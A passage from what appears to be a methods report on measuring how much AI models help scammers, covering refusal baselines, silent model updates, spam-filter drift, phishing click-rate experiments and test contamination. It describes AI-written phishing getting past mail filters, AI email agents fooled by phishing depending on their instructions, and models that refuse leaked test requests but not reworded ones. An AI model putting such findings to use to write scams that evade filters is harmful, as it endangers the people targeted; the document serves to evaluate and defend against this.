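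If uplift is measured against strong open models, the 50 questions were out of date before the researchers published them. Each question was selected only if three strong models agreed on the answer, and two of those models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, were open. Anyone with an unguarded copy of either could therefore already get the accepted answers. Uplift could be large over the small model Qwen2.5-7B but would be close to zero over DeepSeek-V3.

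Brown and colleagues give two reasons for using a weak model as the baseline. The first is that open models have trailed closed ones by at least six months, but AISI's figures suggest that this gap is shrinking, at least for cyber tasks. The second is that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. The second reason will hold for longer, because researchers can keep using the same weak model, but they should then call it a fixed baseline and publish the strongest open model's score next to it.

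The other two conditions can also stop holding. Anthropic has said it wants to narrow Fable 5's biology safeguards, so a guarded model may start answering a question because its developer now considers the topic acceptable. The reference answers may also be wrong, since they are what three models from 2025 agreed on, and a better model that corrected a shared mistake would lose a point.

### When the same model changes during a study

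Everything so far assumes that researchers know which model they are testing. The practitioner who told Paskov and colleagues about new refusals from "the same exact model" had planned an experiment around public models that could run code and install software tools. The practitioner said that a three-month study that missed such an unannounced update would be "comparing apples and oranges".

The damage depends on who gets the new version and when. In the earlier worked example, uplift fell from 2.24 to 1.40 percentage points when only the refusals changed. If that happened to everyone halfway through a study, the result would be about 1.82, which is a valid average for a product that changed during those months but doesn't describe either version. The problem is worse if some participants get the update before others, because differences between people then mix with differences between models.

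The usual remedy is to pin the version by using a dated copy of the model that the provider promises not to change. Practitioners also suggested that providers label each system configuration and let researchers use old versions in a secure environment, without making them public again.

A version label should cover the weights, the system instructions, the classifiers, and what happens to a refused request, because a provider can change the classifiers while keeping the weights fixed. Both releases of Fable 5 had the same name, but their scores on Mercor's test differed by roughly 10 points. If a model has no such label, researchers can check for changes by sending it the same 40 or so misuse requests every week. That is roughly enough to detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 50%, but it would miss a small change.

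Developers eventually retire even pinned versions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company had retired all five of the fraud study's Claude models from its own platforms by November 30, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives shutdown dates in July and October 2026 for the study's two OpenAI models. Less than a year after the study came out, researchers can no longer get half of its 14 models from their developers in the ordinary way. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and says it will preserve the weights of old models, but it acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies.

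Open models are therefore a better choice for the frozen reference model. Anyone who kept a copy of the unguarded Llama model, for example, can still run it. But an open model may be much weaker than the models whose risk matters most. For closed models, researchers should save every reply so that they can at least grade the replies again once the model is no longer available.

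## Testing against spam and scam filters that are updated

Even when a model agrees to write a scam message, the message has to get past a filter. Mail providers update their filters often and rarely announce it. A pass rate, the share of messages that reach the inbox, therefore describes a filter only at the time of the test.

### How a filter decides

Most filters weigh several kinds of evidence and block or flag a message if the total looks suspicious enough.

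| Evidence | What the filter checks | Does a test on message text include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Whether the message really comes from the domain it names, and what that sender has sent before | No |
| Links | Whether the site is on a list of fraudulent ones, and how old it is | Only the address itself |
| Wording | Urgency, requests for money or passwords, similarity to known scams | Yes |
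| User reports | Whether other recipients have marked similar messages as spam | No |

Many filters combine these signs with a learned classifier, a program that sets the weight of each sign from labelled examples.

Testing messages without sender information can overstate uplift, because a model can improve a message's wording but not the sender's history. Suppose a filter that checks only text passes 40% of a model's messages and 20% of a scammer's own, a gap of 20 points. If sender checks would have blocked half of the messages that passed in each group, the real gap is 10 points.

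Even people can't always judge a message from its text alone. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, July 2026) sorted 2,742 messages into scam, clean and uncertain. It labelled 802 of them (29%) uncertain because experts could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address. The share in an ordinary inbox is probably lower, since many of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that how well two AI models classified emails also depended on whether they saw details like the sender's address as well as the text.

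### Concept drift

A filter trained on past messages becomes less accurate as new messages stop resembling them. Researchers call this concept drift. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) separates two kinds of change, which can happen at once. The mix of messages, written P(x), can shift while each feature of a message remains equally good evidence of a scam, as when delivery scams increase before Christmas. What a feature indicates about whether a message is a scam, written P(y|x), can also change. For example, good grammar is weaker evidence that a message is honest now that scammers can use AI.

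Some evidence suggests that scam emails have changed in this way. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), from the security company Barracuda, found that AI-written emails were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing emails were more similar to legitimate emails than older phishing emails were.

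Neither result shows how much accuracy filters have lost. Barracuda sells filters, and it had to infer which emails were AI-written, so it may have counted some polished human writing as AI-written. In the other study, the researchers generated the AI phishing emails themselves, so it shows what criminals could send rather than what they do send.

### Training on earlier messages and testing on later ones

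The simplest way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the messages, train on most of them and test on the rest. This random split makes a filter look more accurate than it is because scammers send many near-copies of the same message, and some copies end up in the training set and others in the test set.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of messages from campaigns in its training set and 60% of messages from new ones. Splitting the messages at random puts nearly every campaign in the training set, so the filter catches about 95% of the test messages. If only 30% of next month's scam messages come from old campaigns, the filter will catch about 70% of them (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%).

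Malware researchers tackled this problem years ago. *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of Android malware detectors, set out rules for a fair test, including that all training data must be older than the test data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that a large share of published detection results are invalid because they break this rule or use an unrealistic mix of harmful and harmless samples. It also points out that data from a single moment can't reveal drift, however researchers split it.

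Fernando and Komninos tested classifiers on about 10,000 web links from each of four collections, dated from 2016 to 2024. The table gives results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The same-year results come from random splits.

| Trained on | Tested on | Phishing links detected | False alarms on harmless links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% |
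| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% |
| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| 2021 | 2021 | 78.4% | 16.9% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 19.7% |

Anyone who saw only the 86.3% would badly overestimate how well the 2016 classifier performed three years later. The apparent recovery in 2021 is also misleading, because the false alarm rate rose along with the detection rate. The difference between the two rates was 76 percentage points in 2016, then 35, 33 and 38 points in the later years.

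The classifier lost half its advantage by 2019 and nothing more by 2024, which is odd for gradual drift. Some of the drop probably comes from differences between the collections rather than the passage of time. Fernando and Komninos also ran time-ordered tests within three other collections, each covering one to three years, where the random forest detected 94% to 97% of phishing links. A benchmark should therefore gather its messages from the same source in the same way every month.

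Researchers should publish the results as a curve, with one point for each month after training. *TESSERACT* reduces such a curve to a single number based on the area under it, which is roughly the average performance over the period. But a filter that detects 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% of scams in successive months has the same average as one that detects 80% every month, even though it is 15 percentage points worse by the fourth month.

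Filters in use are updated over time, and a test can imitate those updates. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) did this for phishing sent from hijacked accounts to the account owner's colleagues and contacts, where a sender's good reputation doesn't show that an email is safe. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained their detector on all the phishing that users had reported or the detector had found so far, then tested it on the following month. It detected 87.3% of attacks in 87 million test emails, close to the 88.6% on its training data. The true rate is probably lower, because attacks that neither the users nor the detector noticed aren't counted as misses. The researchers also counted incidents rather than emails, so that one attack with a hundred identical emails didn't dominate the result.

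Retraining doesn't guarantee steady results, according to the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024). A scam benchmark should therefore include two curves where possible, one for a frozen copy of a filter and one for the same filter with its updates. The frozen curve shows how far the messages have drifted, and the gap between the curves shows how much the updates have achieved. Open-source filters such as SpamAssassin allow this comparison, but nobody outside Google can keep an old copy of Gmail's filter.

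### AI models as scam detectors

If filters start to use general-purpose AI models, benchmark designers need to know how well such models recognise scams. Topcuoglu and colleagues tested nine of these models on their set of labelled messages from Reddit, Google Images and paid volunteers, which included 1,295 scams and 645 clean messages.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best, classifying 65% of messages correctly after seeing ten labelled examples. OpenAI's o1, which the paper calls ChatGPT 4o1, got 64% with a simple instruction and no examples. A program that called every message a scam would have got 47%, the same as the weakest model with that instruction.

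Most of the errors were false alarms or misjudged uncertain messages. The o1 model caught 92% of the scams but recognised only 58% of the clean messages and 23% of the uncertain ones. The published rates imply that it labelled about 620 of the 1,447 clean or uncertain messages as scams. That may be sensible for an uncertain message, but not for a real delivery notice. Llama 3 8B caught more of the scams (98.5%) but recognised only 2% of the clean messages. A benchmark that reported only the share of scams caught would have ranked it first.

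Topcuoglu and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on some of their messages. It classified 59% of 300 messages held back from training correctly, but only 39% of 59,991 messages from a security company, where calling everything a scam would have got 52%. Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same on both, with 61% on the study's own messages and 60% on the company's. The two sets differ by source rather than date, so the comparison doesn't measure drift, but it shows how much a filter's score can depend on whose messages are in the test.

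The study was already dated when it was published. Its Reddit messages are from January to April 2024, and none of the nine models came out after 2024. Today's models would probably do better on the same messages, though today's scams may be harder to recognise. Using 65% as the accuracy of an AI filter in December 2026 would probably understate the strength of the defence and overstate the uplift from a scam-writing model.

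### AI-written mail in working filters

Some researchers have sent AI-written phishing emails through the filters that people use. For *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues took 600 phishing emails from an old public collection and had an AI model reword them in two ways. The table shows the share that each filter let through.

| Filter | Original emails | First reworded set | Second reworded set |
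|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

These increases do not measure uplift, because the study did not include emails reworded by people. The original emails had been public for years and the filter makers may well have trained on them, so any new wording might have passed more often, whoever wrote it. A fair test would also run emails reworded by people through the same filters in the same week.

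Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, published in early 2025, tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o and got very different results from the 2024 figures. Gmail let through 86% of the emails, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%. The margin of error is wide with so few emails (about 75% to 92% for Gmail), but not wide enough to explain the difference. The two studies don't show that Gmail's filter got worse, because they used different emails and probably different senders and accounts.

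Yahoo's large lead over Outlook in blocking scams shrinks when legitimate mail is taken into account. The researchers also sent legitimate AI-written emails, and Yahoo flagged 58% to 66% of them as spam, while Outlook let them all through. Yahoo's flag rate was therefore only 24 to 32 points higher for scams than for legitimate mail, and Outlook's was 4 points higher. Yahoo may have been reacting to something that both kinds of email shared, such as the sending account or the writing style.

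Small tests like these also omit user reports. Suppose a filter lets through 60% of a campaign's first 1,000 messages and then, after recipients complain, 5% of the next 9,000. Only 10.5% of the whole campaign gets through, but a test with 100 messages would give a rate of 60%.

### When a click rate leaves out the filter

Companies that send simulated phishing emails to their own staff usually exempt the emails from filtering, and many researchers do something similar. This is reasonable for studying people, but the click rate then measures only the last stage of the attack, and readers may mistake it for the success rate of the whole.

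The problem can also arise without a formal exemption. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) used a control message based on real spam. Email programs sometimes blocked early versions, so the researchers toned down the text until every program they tested accepted it. The published click rates, 12% for this message and 54% for fully AI-written ones, therefore exclude messages that a filter would have stopped.

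Adding a filter to the test could raise or lower the ratio of clicks on AI-written messages to clicks on ordinary spam. Suppose the filter passes 30% of ordinary spam and 80% of AI-written messages, and the click rates for delivered messages stay at 12% and 54%. Then 3.6% of all the people targeted would click on the spam and 43% on the AI-written messages, raising the ratio from 4.5 to 12. If an update cut the pass rate for AI-written messages to 20%, only 10.8% of the people targeted would click on them, and the ratio would fall to 3.

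Researchers who skip the filter should say so in the same sentence as their result, for example, "54% of people clicked when the message reached their inbox, and we did not measure filtering." To estimate overall success, they also need to measure each message's pass rate in test inboxes with normal filtering, multiply it by that message's click rate, and average the results. They shouldn't borrow a pass rate from another study, because combining a 54% click rate with Teesside University's figures for Yahoo and Outlook would give anything from 5% to 52%.

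Strong filters need to be tested with more messages. If 54 of 60 messages pass the filter and 20% of 200 volunteers click, the combined rate is 18%, give or take about 5 points, and most of the uncertainty comes from the volunteers. If only 6 of the 60 pass and the click rate is the same, the combined rate is 2%, give or take about 1.6 points, and most of the uncertainty comes from the filter test. In that case, recruiting more volunteers would hardly help, but sending more messages to test inboxes would, and it would be cheap.

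### Making a filter test repeatable

A published pass rate should come with the product's name and version, the date and the settings. Settings can matter more than the product. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested AI email agents, which decide for their users whether to open a link. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from under 1% to 97%, depending on whether the agent's instructions stressed security or efficiency.

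Researchers should also record the sending accounts, the language of the messages and what happened to each one, since a spam folder, a quarantine and a warning banner are different outcomes. They should check again a day later, because some services remove messages after delivery.

Evaluators should report the filter's false alarm rate on legitimate mail next to every pass rate, and measure it on a large sample. Heiding and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a phishing detector and reported no false alarms, but they used only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 legitimate emails with no false alarms.

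The choice of legitimate mail also affects how many false alarms a test finds. In Litvak's main test, 98.4% of the legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain. Some instructions that produced few false alarms on those emails produced many more on legitimate emails that linked elsewhere, such as to a shared document or a meeting tool. A benchmark should therefore draw its legitimate mail from ordinary inboxes, with the owners' consent, and include newsletters, invoices and password resets as well as personal messages.

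Online services rarely show a version number for their filters. Researchers can partly make up for this by sending the same reference messages, both scams and honest mail, at every test date. If fewer of the reference scams get through in later rounds, the filter may only have learned to recognise those particular messages. Sending some new scams of the same type each time helps show whether the filter has improved more generally.

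## Testing on people whose awareness changes

A message that gets past the filter still has to persuade someone to act. Researchers can't restore people's earlier awareness, so a click rate describes the people tested at the time they were tested. One widely repeated click rate for AI-written phishing is from 2024.

### Four experiments on targets

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering each a $5 gift card. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the person who receives it.) They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and explained the deception only afterwards. They then assigned people at random to four groups of about 25 and counted how many in each group clicked a link:

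- 12% for a generic email adapted from real spam
- 54% for an email written by human experts
- 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself
- 56% for AI emails that a person checked and could correct

The 42-point gap between the automated emails and the generic one is too large to explain by chance, even in groups this small. The rates are much less certain. With 25 people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the true difference could be 25 points in either direction.

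The experts also wrote only one email, about an interdisciplinary research project, and sent it to their whole group. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, based on what it found online. The AI's tailored emails therefore did as well as one well-chosen human email, which is less impressive than matching experts who tailor every message.

Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked a link or claimed their gift card within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others never checked their email, so the true click rates may be higher. But everyone who clicked is among the 60 by definition, so leaving out the other 41 would overcorrect, raising the overall click rate from about 44% to 73%.

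*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run on 7,741 people at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, emails personalised by AI from 10.0%, and emails personalised by people from 24.2%. The AI emails cost about three cents each and used only information from a web search for the recipient's address.

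In a further breakdown of these results by the security-training company Phishing Tackle, generic emails did slightly better when people wrote them (4.1%) than when AI did (3.7%). AI therefore gave no advantage at this university until it had personal details to work with. Only 100 people received the handwritten personalised emails, so the true rate for those could be about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10.0%.

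Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own computers and did not optimise the attack, so they regard their result as a lower bound. A stronger model might come closer to the human writers.

Brigham Young University publicised a result in September 2026 that favours AI, but the experiment behind it is much older. Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, showed 25 people 12 personalised text messages each, printed on paper. GPT-4 had written half and students the other half. Participants sorted the messages from most to least tempting and marked the point above which they would have clicked. They said they would click on 28% of the AI messages and 21% of the human ones. They correctly guessed who had written a message 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

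A gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The student writers, who worked in early 2023, had 15 minutes of class time to write up to four messages for extra credit. But the researchers discarded the students' weakest messages and picked GPT-4's at random, which should have helped the students.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes a week-long experiment in which 22 people each chatted with both an AI agent and a human operator. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) complied with the AI and four (18%) with the human. Participants also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

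Only six more people complied with the AI than with the human. Everyone met both partners, so the significance of this difference depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard paired test gives p = 0.03. If even one of them did not, p is at least 0.07. The partners also recommended different apps (the AI a productivity tool, the human a puzzle game), so some people may have preferred one app. The AI's higher trust scores are stronger evidence that it was better at building a relationship.

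The same researchers ran romance-scam conversations through three moderation tools meant to detect harmful text, and the tools flagged none of the conversations. Each message looks like ordinary friendly conversation. A benchmark that used such tools to grade harm would have scored this scam zero, although nearly half of the participants did what the AI asked.

| Experiment | People tested | Generic messages | Human comparison | AI | What counted as success |
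|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% (experts) | 54% | Clicking a link |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 24.2% (personalised by hand) | 10.0% | Clicking a link |
| Francia and colleagues | 25 | Not tested | 21% (students) | 28% | Saying they would click |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | 22 | Not tested | 18% (briefly trained staff) | 46% | Agreeing to try an app |

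### Why the results disagree

AI outperformed people only when the people had little practice. It beat students writing under time pressure and university staff with six hours of training, tied with phishing experts, and lost to researchers who tailored each email by hand. The human writers' skill is the most likely explanation, but the four experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

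Whether uplift is positive can depend on the baseline. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, AI-personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, which was 6.1 percentage points higher than generic emails but 14.2 points lower than handwritten personalised ones. Generic email is the better baseline for gangs that send bulk email, because they could never tailor thousands of messages by hand. When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote four personalised emails, each took about 34 minutes. At that speed, one person could write 14 in an eight-hour day and would get three or four clicks at the 24.2% rate for handwritten emails. A thousand AI emails would get 100 clicks at the 10.0% rate.

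For romance scams, even an experienced human operator would no longer be an adequate comparison for an automated agent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* interviewed 34 scam-compound insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. An automated agent therefore competes with people who already have AI help, but the experiment included no AI-assisted human operators.

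Personal details help a phishing email only when they fit the recipient. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o wrote using increasing amounts of information about the participants' jobs.

| What the model knew | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
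| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last group of emails did clearly better than the first. Participants' comments suggest why more detail doesn't always help. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, which their job didn't involve. Other participants said a real colleague would have called or used Microsoft Teams. Czybik and colleagues similarly found the highest click rates among people with a low to medium amount of public information, not those with the most. A model that researches people more accurately could therefore give more uplift even if its writing doesn't improve.

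The setting affects click rates at least as much. In the workplace survey, participants said they would click in 31.9% of responses to the least personalised emails, while 3.9% of the people who received generic emails at Czybik's university clicked. The emails differed, but survey participants also read every message and risked nothing by saying they would click, whereas people with a full inbox ignore much of what arrives. Heiding's volunteers were somewhere in between. They received the emails in their real inboxes, but they had just signed up for a university study, and the researchers' sample emails offered university research work.

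Results from large field tests also differ. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment with 36,699 recipients at organisations of various sizes, in which AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies. A click rate measured at one university is a poor estimate for a small firm, even if the university test had many participants.

Even similar experiments by the same group can give very different click rates. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of 112 people by Heiding's group, GPT-4's emails had a rate of 30–44% and emails written with a human method had 69–79%. The later experiment put both at 54%. Heiding and colleagues present this as AI catching up with experts, but much of the gap closed because the rate for human emails fell by 15 to 25 points, while the rate for AI emails rose by 10 to 24. The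 control rate also fell, from 19–28% to 12%, so the later participants may have been warier or the control email less tempting.

These differences make it unwise to infer a trend from published click rates. A 54% rate from one team in 2024 and a 10% rate from another in 2026 wouldn't show that people had become five times harder to fool.

### How the 54% figure outlived its setting

In its 2025 report, Microsoft described a 4.5-fold increase in click rates, from 12% for "standard attempts" to 54% for AI-automated emails. Both rates come from the experiment on 101 people. Microsoft cites Heiding and colleagues' 2024 paper for its claim about profits, and that paper contains both the profit estimate and the two click rates.

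Microsoft's passage leaves out that each rate came from about 25 people recruited around universities. It also leaves out that emails written by human experts got the same 54%. Without that result, readers will credit the whole increase to AI. The "standard attempts" it mentions were a single, toned-down spam email.

Microsoft screens billions of emails a day, so a reader could easily assume that the 54% describes real attacks on its customers. The date is less misleading, because the report covers the year to June 2025 and the sample emails in the paper mention deadlines in November 2024.

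In June 2026, Heiding and colleagues published the same experiment in a journal, with the same 101 participants and the same four click rates. Someone searching for evidence today can find the 54% figure in documents from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and mistake one small experiment for three separate confirmations.

The Brigham Young result changed more when the press reported it. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, a news article from September 2026, says that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases". In the original study, Francia and colleagues estimated an 80.3% probability, given the data and the assumptions of one statistical model, that AI messages were even slightly better at getting clicks. The same model gave only a 19.9% probability that AI raised the odds of a click by more than half. KSL doesn't mention that 25 people took part, that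 the AI was GPT-4, or that the difference was not statistically significant.

KSL also quotes the university as saying that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than those from a generic organisation. That number probably comes from the workplace survey, where 2.3 is the odds ratio between the most and least detailed emails. An odds ratio compares clicks to non-clicks, so it exaggerates the difference when clicks are common. The click rates for those emails were 43.0% and 31.9%, a ratio of about 1.3. Emails that mentioned a coworker had a click rate of 47.3%, about 1.5 times the 31.0% for those that appeared to come from a department or organisation.

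Benchmark developers can't stop others from shortening their results, but they can supply a short version that keeps the essentials. For Heiding's experiment, it could read, "In November 2024, 54% of about 25 university volunteers clicked on AI-written emails, the same share as for an expert's email." That sentence is hardly longer than Microsoft's and would be much harder to misread.

### Whether training and warnings work

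Experts still disagree about the value of phishing training. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, collects expert views on the debate. Training matters for a benchmark only if it makes people wary enough, for long enough, to change the measured uplift.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long workplace study, found that staff who received simulated phishing emails followed by immediate feedback became 52% less susceptible within six to eight months. The paper acknowledges that using random groups and analysing results month by month did not fully rule out other explanations. A result from one workplace is also weak evidence that training halves clicks everywhere.

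A click rate can change for reasons other than awareness. In the study, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of the successful phishes, so they were roughly three times as likely as their colleagues to be caught. A company that hires many people between two tests could therefore see its click rate rise even if no individual has become less careful.

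Holidays can have the opposite effect. About a quarter of staff were on leave in any given week of the summer, and almost everyone was away for one week in August. Many emails sent in those weeks were read late or not at all. Researchers who compared March with August would mistake absence for better judgement, so they should test in the same month each year.

At least 35.5% of the staff fell for at least one simulated email. This is consistent with the much lower rates that other studies report for single messages, because a person with a 3.6% chance of clicking each month has about a 36% chance of clicking at least once in a year. Readers should check whether a study reports the rate per message or the share of people who ever clicked.

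The kind of training may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier field experiments, describes one from 2017 with 355 students and staff at a university. Some learned rules for spotting phishing, some had mindfulness training, which teaches people to pay closer attention to the requests in a message, and some had no training. Ten days later, people with mindfulness training were less likely than those in the other two groups to fall for a simulated phishing email. Rules such as "look for spelling mistakes" are probably even less useful now, because AI-written scams rarely contain any.

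Ten days is too short to show how long an effect lasts, and *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* can't show it either because the training continued throughout the year. To measure how quickly people forget, researchers would have to stop training some participants and test separate groups of them one, three, six and twelve months later.

How quickly people forget their training could greatly affect a benchmark's results. Suppose training lowers the click rate for a scam message from 10% to 6%, and half of the remaining benefit disappears every three months. The same message would then have a click rate of about 6.8% one month after training and 9% after six months. Someone comparing the two results would think that scams had become more effective, when people had only forgotten what they learned. Researchers should therefore record when participants last had training.

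Training can also protect people from familiar scams but not new ones. At Czybik's university, few people clicked on generic emails, but more than twice as many clicked on personalised ones. Phishing Tackle interprets this to mean that staff had learned to ignore templates but were not prepared for messages containing true details about them. That is plausible, but the experiment had no untrained group to test it. A benchmark should include at least one type of message that people haven't practised on, because real scammers can switch to it.

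Asking people how well they spot phishing is no substitute for testing them. In the workplace survey by Francia and colleagues, 93% of participants were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing, yet in 37% of responses participants said they would click. Neither confidence nor previous experience of phishing significantly predicted who would click.

### Repeating a test with fresh participants

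To find out whether people have become harder to fool, researchers have to repeat a test while changing as little else as possible. Each round should use new people from the same population, because taking part teaches people what to look for, especially if the researchers explain the deception afterwards.

Some messages should be anchor items that stay the same between rounds, so that a change in clicks isn't due to better or worse writing. Others should be new messages from the frozen reference model, since old ones become dated. In this invented example, 10% of people clicked on AI-written messages in the first round.

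| A year later | Click rate | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| New people, new messages from the same model | 9% | People in general have become warier |
| New people, original messages | 8% | The messages have also become dated or familiar |
| Original people, original messages | 5% | These people also learned from the first test |

Researchers who retested only the original participants would report that susceptibility had halved, but the best estimate for the wider population is a fall from 10% to 9%.

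Each round also needs messages written without the model under test, because clicks can fall without uplift falling. If clicks fall from 10% to 8% on AI-written messages and from 4% to 2% on the others, people have become warier, but the uplift is still 6 points. Uplift falls only if clicks on the AI-written messages drop by more than clicks on the others.

Personalised messages differ for each participant, so researchers can't reuse the same text in every round. They should instead use the same model, instructions and number of search results each time. They should also check how many of the profiles are accurate in each round. Heiding and colleagues' system produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of participants. If that share fell because people had made more of their information private, the click rate could fall too, even if people were no more suspicious.

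New participants may still have heard about an earlier round from friends or colleagues. Researchers can reduce this by rotating between several similar organisations and sending different messages on the same day, so that one person's warning doesn't spoil the whole test.

### How many people a test needs

Large differences are easy to detect, but changes in awareness are likely to be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two click rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

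n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 10% to 8%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200. It divides by the difference squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 54% (generic and AI emails in Heiding's experiment) | About 16 |
| 3.9% and 10.0% (generic and AI-personalised emails in Czybik's) | About 270 |
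| 54% and 44% (AI against a slightly weaker expert) | About 390 |
| 21.3% and 28.0% (students and GPT-4) | About 650 |
| 10% and 8% (a modest rise in awareness) | About 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% (the rise in the invented example) | About 13,500 |

Heiding and colleagues calculated before their experiment that they needed 100 to 125 people in total, assuming a large effect. A sample that size was enough to show that AI beats a generic email, but far too small to establish that it equals an expert. The text-message pilot by Francia and colleagues had 150 messages of each kind instead of 650. Each person judged 12 messages, and some people click on almost anything, so the pilot also provided weaker evidence than it would have with 150 separate people per group.

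Detecting a change in uplift takes even more people, because it involves four click rates, each with its own margin of error. Suppose the click rate on AI-written messages falls from 10% to 8% while the rate on the others stays at 4%, so that uplift falls from 6 points to 4. Detecting that change takes about 4,700 people in each of four groups, or nearly 19,000 in total. Czybik and colleagues had less than half that many recipients in all.

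Few teams can run a test that large alone. Teams could combine results from several organisations that already send simulated phishing to their staff, if they all use the same messages and the same definition of a click. A smaller test can still detect large changes. With 1,000 people per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the click rate from 10% to about 6.5%. If the test finds no significant change, the team should report the range of changes consistent with the data.

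## Preventing contamination of test items and control groups

People who have taken part in one phishing test are harder to fool in the next, and a model can also respond differently to test items it has seen before. This test-item contamination makes the model's score a poor guide to how it would respond to a scammer's own request. Studies with human participants can also have control-group contamination, in which people assigned to work without AI use it anyway. Recruiting more people or writing more items doesn't fix either problem.

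### How test items reach a model

Developers train models on text from the web, so a published list of scam requests can end up in the training data. They may also use public lists of harmful requests in safety training, as examples of what to refuse. A model that can search the web may find the list during the test.

Keeping the items private blocks only some of these routes. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination, which for a scam benchmark would look like this:

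- **Direct:** the training data included the item, perhaps reworded or translated.
- **Derivative:** the item is private, but the training data included the news report or police warning behind it.
- **Temporal:** the item asks for a prediction, such as how a new fraud will spread, and the training data already included the outcome.
- **Distributional:** the item is new but follows such a familiar pattern that the model can answer without the intended reasoning.
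- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test.

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only when it lets a model score by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that learned about refund scams from news reports can pass that knowledge on to real scammers, so a test of how much the model helps them should count that knowledge.

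### Why misuse tests can err in both directions

Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. In a hacking test, for example, a model that remembers the published solution to a challenge may pass without being able to break into a system it has never seen.

Leaked prompts can also lower a misuse score, because a model that has learned to refuse those particular requests looks safer on the test than it would with new wording. Suppose a model's messages succeed 2 percentage points more often than a scammer's own. If it refuses 95% of the leaked requests, its measured uplift is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 points. If it refuses only 70% of new requests, its uplift on those is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points.

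A score that combines refusals with ability can contain both errors. They may partly cancel out, which makes the total look reasonable and the problem harder to notice.

### Checking for exposure

No single check covers every route.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private twin set | A different result on equally hard items that the model hasn't seen | Anything that affects both sets equally |
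| Reworded items | Reliance on the exact wording | Answers learned in a more general form |
| Items written after the training cutoff | Performance on items that can't have been in the training data | Familiar patterns, and wrongly stated cutoff dates |
| Marker strings | Whether the model has seen the benchmark's files | Copies that leave out the marker |
| Search logs | Answers found during the test | Exposure during training |

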